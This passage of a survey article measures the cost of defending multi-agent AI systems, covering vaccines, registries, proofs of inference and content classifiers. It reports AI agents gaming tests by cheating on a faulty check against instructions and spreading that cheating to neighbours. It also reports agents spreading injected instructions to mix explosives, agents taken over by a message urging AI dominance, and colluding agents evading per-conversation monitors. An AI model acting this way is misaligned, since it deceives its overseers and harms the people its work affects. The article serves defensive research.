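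*Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026) reports much weaker results for Cowpox. In its tests, also with 128 agents, the attack often reached nearly every agent at least once despite the cure. Its figures for agents misbehaving in a given round are less informative, because they stop at round 24, before the recovery that Wu and colleagues saw between rounds 32 and 50. Ma and colleagues also object that cured agents keep choosing the same picture, which makes their conversations uniform, a problem Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

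In Ma and colleagues' alternative, every agent privately simulates its next chats, playing several different characters. A healthy agent varies its choice of picture with the character, while an infected one keeps choosing the attacker's. The program then deletes the newest picture or searches the album by repeatedly halving it. At most seven of the 128 agents were ever infected, and four of them could have carried the attack from the start.

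This protection takes far more computation than Cowpox. With four characters in two pairs and three model calls per rehearsed chat, each agent makes at least six extra calls per round, compared with an average of 1.5 for its real chat, an overhead of at least 400%. This percentage stays the same as agents are added, because no agent has to consult the others.

### Vaccines and warnings

A memory or a sentence in an agent's instructions can also provide some immunity, using far fewer tokens. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. An attacker instructed one agent to mix chemicals that would explode, and the agents could spread the instruction by messaging one another. Some agents received a "vaccine", a false memory of safely handling an unrelated malicious request. In the passive version, the agent remembered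 refusing the request, and in the active version it also remembered warning its colleagues. Other agents received general safety instructions.

Robustness is the share of runs without an explosion. Cooperation is the share of harmless but unusual requests that agents accepted in a separate test. The figures are averages over five OpenAI models, all now old.

| Defence | Robustness | Cooperation |
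|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |
| Passive safety instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active safety instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |

The safety instructions made the agents refuse many more harmless requests, while the vaccines left cooperation almost unchanged. With 180 runs per defence, the active vaccine's gain in robustness is clear, but the passive vaccine's could be due to chance. Results also varied by model, with the passive vaccine leaving GPT-4o mini's robustness at 50% and the active one lowering GPT-3.5's from 86.1% to 80.6%.

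A vaccine adds a fixed number of tokens per agent. A 300-token vaccine that each agent rereads in 20 model calls adds 6,000 tokens per agent, or six million for 1,000 agents. Peigné and colleagues tested only seven agents, so it is unknown whether the protection holds for 1,000. If vaccinated agents stop the attack close to where it enters, robustness could stay near 90% in a system of any size. But if the attack reached ten laboratories like the one tested, with the same chance of an explosion in each, all ten would survive only 35% of the time. The active vaccine may also make computation grow quadratically again during an attack, because every agent might warn every other.

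More recent models may need less protection. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly altered persuasive messages, kept those that spread best, and released them in teams of six coding agents. A message urging AI dominance over humans infected teams running Gemini 3 Flash or DeepSeek V3.2 but not those running GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding a brief warning about such messages to each agent's instructions made the agents almost completely immune. Messages also spread poorly when the first infected agent could reach only one other, which further supports limiting the links between agents. For larger networks, the study used a chain of brief meetings between agents, which can measure whether a message survives being passed on many times but not how it spreads through a population.

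### Cheating in networks of 256 live agents

Some experiments have run larger networks using live agents instead of rule-based ones. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) built 12 networks of 256 positions, with six neighbours for each position. About three quarters of the positions held live agents running GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that code could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. In every round, each agent saw its neighbours' latest code, and one planted agent always cheated.

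On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% of agents over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Copying alone does not explain the cheating, because the 11% who cheated at first far outnumbered the planted cheater's six neighbours. Vaid found that seeing honest colleagues fail the test also led some agents to cheat. No agent cheated on a second problem, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

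Vaid's smaller experiments changed only what agents saw, so they give better evidence of cause. In one, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat still cheated. The table combines such results with the k × p threshold for six neighbours. The last column is a rough upper estimate, because the experiments differed and neighbours overlap.

| What the agents saw | Share who cheated | New cheaters per cheater |
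|---|---|---|
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% | 5.6 |
| An unmarked cheat | 76% | 4.6 |
| A cheat judged by the reviewer | 34% | 2.1 |
| An unmarked cheat and one warning from an honest agent | 15% | 0.9 |
| An unmarked cheat and two warnings | 2.5% | 0.15 |

By this estimate, a reviewer that catches nearly every cheat would slow the spread without stopping it, while a warning could bring it below the threshold. Warnings in the networks held cheating to 12%, compared with 30% without them, but they had to come early. Once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid suggests testing whether it helps to remove rejected cheats from the shared record, which would take almost no computation.

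The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted.

Half the networks were grids in which an agent's neighbours were also one another's neighbours. In such a grid, only 3t(t + 1) agents lie within t steps of the first cheater. An attack starting from one agent would therefore need at least 18 rounds to reach 1,000 agents and 577 to reach a million, instead of 10 and 20. Cheating reached 26% of agents in the grids and 34% in networks with shuffled links, but the experiment was too small to rule out chance as the cause of the difference.

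### Timing numerical checks for a drone swarm

Defences that need no language model are much easier to time at large sizes. Homaei, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms*, protected a language model that reads reports from ground sensors and decides which sensor each drone should visit to collect data. The drones do not make their own decisions, so this is one agent with many inputs, not a population of agents. An attacker falsifies the reports to misdirect the drones. All five layers of the defence are ordinary code:

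1. The first verifies a cryptographic tag and checks that the reported values are physically possible.
2. The second compares reported signal loss and battery levels with its own predictions.
3. The third checks whether the amount of waiting data could have changed as reported.
4. The fourth corrects schedules that neglect a sensor for too long.
5. The fifth keeps a tamper-evident log and switches to a simple fixed scheduler if rejections continue.

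Homaei and colleagues timed the first four layers on artificial reports.

| Ground sensors | Drones | Time per round | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 0.047 ms | 1 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.260 ms | 5.5-fold |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.031 ms | 64.2-fold |

When the number of sensors rose 50-fold, the time rose 64.2-fold, which is between linear growth (50-fold) and growth in proportion to n log n (115.3-fold). Growth should be faster in larger swarms, because the second layer, which took 96% of the time at the largest size, makes a calculation for every pair of a drone and a sensor. If both numbers rise together, the time grows quadratically. At the measured 0.06 microseconds per pair, 1,000 drones and 20,000 sensors would take about 1.2 seconds, a quarter of the five seconds available for each decision. With 50 drones, the checks used 0.06% of that period.

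Fast detection alone did not protect the mission. In tests with three drones and 20 sensors, the attack raised data losses to 3.1 times their normal level. With only the first layer running, the system rejected every false report, but losses rose to 5.6 times normal because it kept using the last report it had accepted, which became increasingly outdated. Adding the fixed scheduler reduced losses to 2.2 times normal. The attack tests did not include larger swarms, so the timings for 50 drones are not evidence that the response would work as well at that size.

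## Measurements of identity systems and deployed monitors

Of the kinds of verification, establishing who sent a message takes the least computation, and ordinary code does it in about a millisecond. The first layer of the drone defence, which checks a cryptographic tag on each report, is an example. Establishing which model wrote a message takes roughly 40 to 95 times as long as running the model. Screening text for harmful content falls in between, and one system that Anthropic described in 2025 increased computation by about a quarter. Most of these measurements come from pairs of agents or single conversations, not large connected systems.

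### Keys, certificates and groups

Two agents that share a secret key can tag each message with a code that nobody without the key could compute. If every pair needs its own key, 1,000 agents need 499,500 keys. Digital signatures avoid this growth. Each agent signs with a private key and publishes a matching public key, which lets anyone check its signatures but not forge them. A registry then issues a certificate linking each public key to an agent's name, so 1,000 agents need 1,000 certificates.

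A group of agents can keep its messages private, which signatures don't do, by sharing one encryption key. It has to replace that key whenever a member leaves or an attacker may have learned it. Sending the new key to each member separately takes one encryption per recipient. Messaging Layer Security (MLS), an internet standard from 2023, instead arranges the members as the leaves of a binary tree, where each branching point has a key that only the members below it know. In a group of eight, an agent that replaces its keys encrypts new secrets three times: once for the agent beside it, once for the next pair and once for the other four. Each time the group doubles in size, replacing keys takes one more encryption.

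| | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys, one for every pair | 45 | 4,950 | 499,500 |
| Certificates, one for every agent | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Encryptions to replace a group key, one per recipient | 9 | 99 | 999 |
| Encryptions to replace a group key, with a full tree | 4 | 7 | 10 |

The last row assumes that every branching point has a key. When a member leaves, MLS deletes the keys that member knew. Until other members replace them, an update needs more encryptions, in the worst case almost one per member. Every member must also receive each update, so the number of deliveries grows linearly with group size even when no keys are missing. Because a shared key shows only that some member wrote a message, MLS also requires the sender to sign it.

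An agent that has been misled can still produce a valid signature. The compromised worker in the coding team still has its private key, so it would sign the dangerous line and the reviewer would find the signature valid, without the attacker having to steal the key. Signatures do stop one compromised agent from posing as fifty, which matters for any defence that counts votes, and they help investigators trace a bad line to the agent that sent it.

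### What a registry adds to each task

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, built a registry for agents and measured its cost. A central service, the Provider, controls which agents may contact one another:

1. A person proves their identity to the Provider and registers an agent, with a policy listing who may contact it.
2. The owner leaves a supply of one-time public keys for the agent with the Provider.
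3. When agent B wants to contact agent A, the Provider checks A's policy and gives B A's address and one of A's one-time keys.
4. A and B use their keys to derive a shared secret, and A sends B an encrypted token that expires after a set time or number of requests.
5. B attaches the token to its requests and sends them directly to A, without going through the Provider.

Registering an agent took the Provider 213 milliseconds of computation, mostly to issue certificates and update its records. Looking up a contact took 1.46 milliseconds. The table scales these times up for a Provider that handles one operation at a time.

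| Provider's computing time | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering every agent once | 2.1 s | 21 s | 3.5 minutes |
| One lookup for each of five contacts per agent | 0.07 s | 0.7 s | 7 s |
| One lookup for every possible contact | 0.13 s | 14 s | 24 minutes |

The registry's work, which uses no tokens, therefore grows linearly with the number of agents if each agent has a fixed number of contacts, and quadratically if every agent contacts every other.

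Syros and colleagues also estimated the delay SAGA adds to three tasks, such as arranging a meeting, with two agents and the Provider each on a different continent. SAGA added 0.165 seconds to tasks that took between 28 and 365 seconds, or less than 0.6%. The agents ran models that are now old, and the same delay would be a larger percentage of the total time with faster models. Because each task involved only two agents, the results do not show how the Provider would perform if thousands of agents asked for contacts at once.

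SAGA stopped seven of the eight attacks that Syros and colleagues tried. In the eighth, a malicious agent already held a valid token, so its requests got through until the token ran out. If tokens allow ten requests each, a compromised agent with tokens for five contacts can send 50 more requests without contacting the Provider again. In a system of 1,000 agents, one with tokens for all the others can send 9,990. Halving the limit per token would halve these totals but double the number of lookups in ordinary use.

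### Protecting the registry itself

All of this assumes an honest Provider. Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, carried out 16 attacks from a compromised Provider, including registering users without checking their identity and allowing contacts that a policy forbids. They compared several ways of protecting the Provider against such attacks. The baseline runs on three copies of the database, which protects it if one copy crashes but not if one returns false data.

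| Version of the Provider | Contact requests handled, compared with the baseline | Delay added to a task |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 0.32 s |
| With a monitor | about 95% | 0.33–0.34 s |
| With auditors | about 85% | 0.33–0.34 s |
| Byzantine-resilient copies | about 1% | 2.45 s |

The Byzantine-resilient version of the Provider runs an agreement protocol among four copies, the minimum for withstanding one compromised copy. The extra delay is tolerable because the models took between 8 and 34 seconds per task. The loss of capacity is more serious, because an operator would need about 100 times as many of these Providers to handle as many contacts as before, assuming the load could be divided evenly among them.

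This is still far better for a large system than agreement among all the agents, because the number of messages per decision depends on how many compromised copies the operator wants to withstand, not on the number of agents. Four copies can serve 1,000 agents or a million. Withstanding two compromised copies takes seven copies in total, and withstanding three takes ten, which Laws and colleagues found lowered capacity only slightly further.

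The monitor compares the requests that reach the Provider with the resulting changes in the database. It detected every attack in the test after a short delay, but it works only if the attacker does not also control the monitor. Auditors send the Provider test requests and check the answers, so they don't need access to its machines. In the experiment, they made three useful checks every 15 seconds. The compromised Provider corrupted 30% of all requests, so the auditors had a 98.6% chance of catching it within a minute. If it corrupted only one request in 1,000, they would need about four hours for a 95% chance of catching it. A Provider that targeted a single user might never corrupt an auditor's request.

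Laws and colleagues also propose giving the strongest protection only to the agents that need it. They divide the records among Providers and make only some of them Byzantine-resilient. With one resilient Provider in ten, the average delay was 0.63 seconds, about twice the baseline. An attacker who compromised one of the other nine could tamper with about a tenth of the records.

### Proving which model wrote an answer

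A signature identifies an agent but not the model it runs on. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), users today cannot check whether a routing service has secretly switched to a cheaper model or an attacker has altered the text in transit. In a multi-agent system, an attacker could similarly replace an agent's model with one trained to cause harm and keep signing with the agent's key.

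A cryptographic proof can rule this out. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a system that does so for models with published weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour:

1. The company running the model publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights.
2. It runs a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, so the same input always gives exactly the same output.
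3. It expresses the calculation as equations, many of them very long sums. A procedure called sumcheck replaces a claim about a sum of a billion terms with 30 short rounds, each with a random challenge that a false claim is extremely unlikely to survive.
4. It reveals values at random positions to show that the equations used the weights in the commitment.

The result is a worst-case guarantee, as long as the cryptographic assumptions hold. Solberg measured how much computation it requires on one graphics processor (GPU) with Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights.

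| Text covered by one proof | Running the model | Proving the result | Ratio | Price of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request of 4,096 tokens | 1.9 s | 92.5 s | 50 | 6.4 cents |
| Four requests of 4,096 tokens | 5.6 s | 253 s | 45 | 17.6 cents |
| One request of 16,384 tokens | 9.6 s | 398 s | 41 | 28 cents |

The ratio for the first row would be about 90 if the comparison used faster software to run the model. Anthropic's FlashProve has a similar overhead of 70 to 95 times, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). FlashProve handles a model with 400 billion weights and keeps them secret, but by default each proof covers only one token of the answer.

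The overhead of these proofs has fallen quickly. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still estimated that proofs take thousands of times as much computation as running a model, based on zkLLM, a 2024 system. Solberg calculates that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per weight and token, partly because it ran on a newer GPU. Much of the remaining overhead is hard to avoid. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that a proof has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation and uses a kind of arithmetic that AI chips are not designed for.

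The total computation for proving grows linearly with the number of agents, but each agent adds a lot. If each agent made five requests of 4,096 tokens, proving all of them would cost 32 cents per agent. For 1,000 agents, that would be $320 and more than five days on one GPU. The overhead would be about 5,000% at any number of agents. Random audits would reduce the overhead. The 29 audits that usually expose an attacker who controls a tenth of the agents would cost about $9, but in a system of 1,000 agents they would still take more computation than all the agents' own work.

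Checking the proofs can also take a lot of computation. One Sable proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 mebibytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. If 1,000 agents each produced one proof and checked everyone else's, together they would need about 217 days of processor time. A single checker could verify all 1,000 proofs in a little over five hours and sign the results, but the other agents would have to trust that checker.

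Companies can use less computation by accepting a weaker guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the company commits to a record of the whole calculation and then reveals only the values along a path through the network. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM needed 388 seconds to produce a full proof of the same model's result. Xia and colleagues list other alternatives. Special hardware requires trust in its manufacturer, repeating the calculation elsewhere requires at least one honest company, and fingerprints of a model's internal values give only statistical assurance.

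A proof also doesn't show whether the input was safe. If the coding worker reads the poisoned page and writes the dangerous line, the proof will correctly show that the approved model wrote it. The proven model is not exactly the original, either. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time, although similar versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests.

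### Monitors for harmful content

A monitor that reads content can catch some of what signatures and proofs miss. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes one of the few such monitors whose computing overhead a company has published. One classifier reads what the user sends, and another scores the model's answer as the model writes it. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. To estimate the overhead, it calculated how many tokens the classifiers would process for 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, its chat service.

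The classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. With the classifiers, the model refused more than 95% of attempts to get around its safeguards in tests, compared with 14% without the classifiers.

Anthropic's follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), describes a system that also uses the model's internal activity. The model has already computed these values, so scoring them with a small formula adds almost no computation. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a larger classifier, much as in the two-stage auditing of agents' actions. The system took about 40 times less computation than running a large classifier on every exchange, and it refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

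If agents' ordinary requests are refused at the same rates, the difference between the rates adds up over long tasks. An agent that makes 20 model calls would have a 7.3% chance of at least one wrongful refusal at 0.38% per call, but only 1% at 0.05%. In a system of 1,000 such agents, the expected number of wrongful refusals would fall from 76 to 10.

The overhead of such a monitor should stay roughly constant as agents are added, because it depends on how much text the models process. But these results come from separate conversations, and the classifiers are meant to detect forbidden content such as instructions for making weapons. The results do not measure how well a monitor would detect a compromised agent whose messages look like routine work. Colluding agents that split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces could also evade a monitor that evaluates each conversation separately.

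### Many separate agents and one connected system

How to read any report about a large population of agents depends on whether the agents are connected. A company might run a million assistants that each serve one customer and never exchange messages. If it monitors each one separately, the percentage overhead is the same as for a single assistant. Such a service would provide good data on false alarms and compute use, but little on how an attack spreads between agents or how much compute it takes to check their links.

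DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes a project whose platform, Prove2Me, helped Anthropic's model Claude produce the first computer-verified proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. AI agents and people could work in parallel on a shared tree of mathematical statements, and the Lean proof checker verified the links between the statements. In 11 days, the project proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, or about 2,700 a day, with 13 million lines of code.

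The check that ensured the proof was correct also protected it from bad contributions. A compromised agent could have wasted computing time or proved something useless, but it could not have got Lean to accept a false proof. The amount of checking depends on the length of the proofs, not on the number of pairs of agents. However, few tasks have a checker this reliable. The published totals measure output, and calculating the defence's overhead would also require the number of agents and Lean's computing time.

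Little is public about the cost of defending large connected systems in ordinary business use, and official guidance mostly covers who can apply each control. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. An organisation that governs every agent can issue every certificate, inspect every agent and shut any of them down, but once other organisations' agents take part, it can do this only for its own. Reid and colleagues identify standards for agent identity as one of the gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to fill.

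*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) likewise treats the registration and discovery of agents as one of four foundations for security in open networks. SAGA currently covers only the simpler case of one central Provider, and Syros and colleagues note that protocols for several Providers to work together still need to be designed. With several Providers, the number of agreements between them could again grow quadratically. If 50 organisations each ran a registry and negotiated separately with every other, they would need 1,225 agreements. A shared authority that certified all the registries would need only 50, but an attacker who compromised it could vouch for false agents in all 50 organisations.
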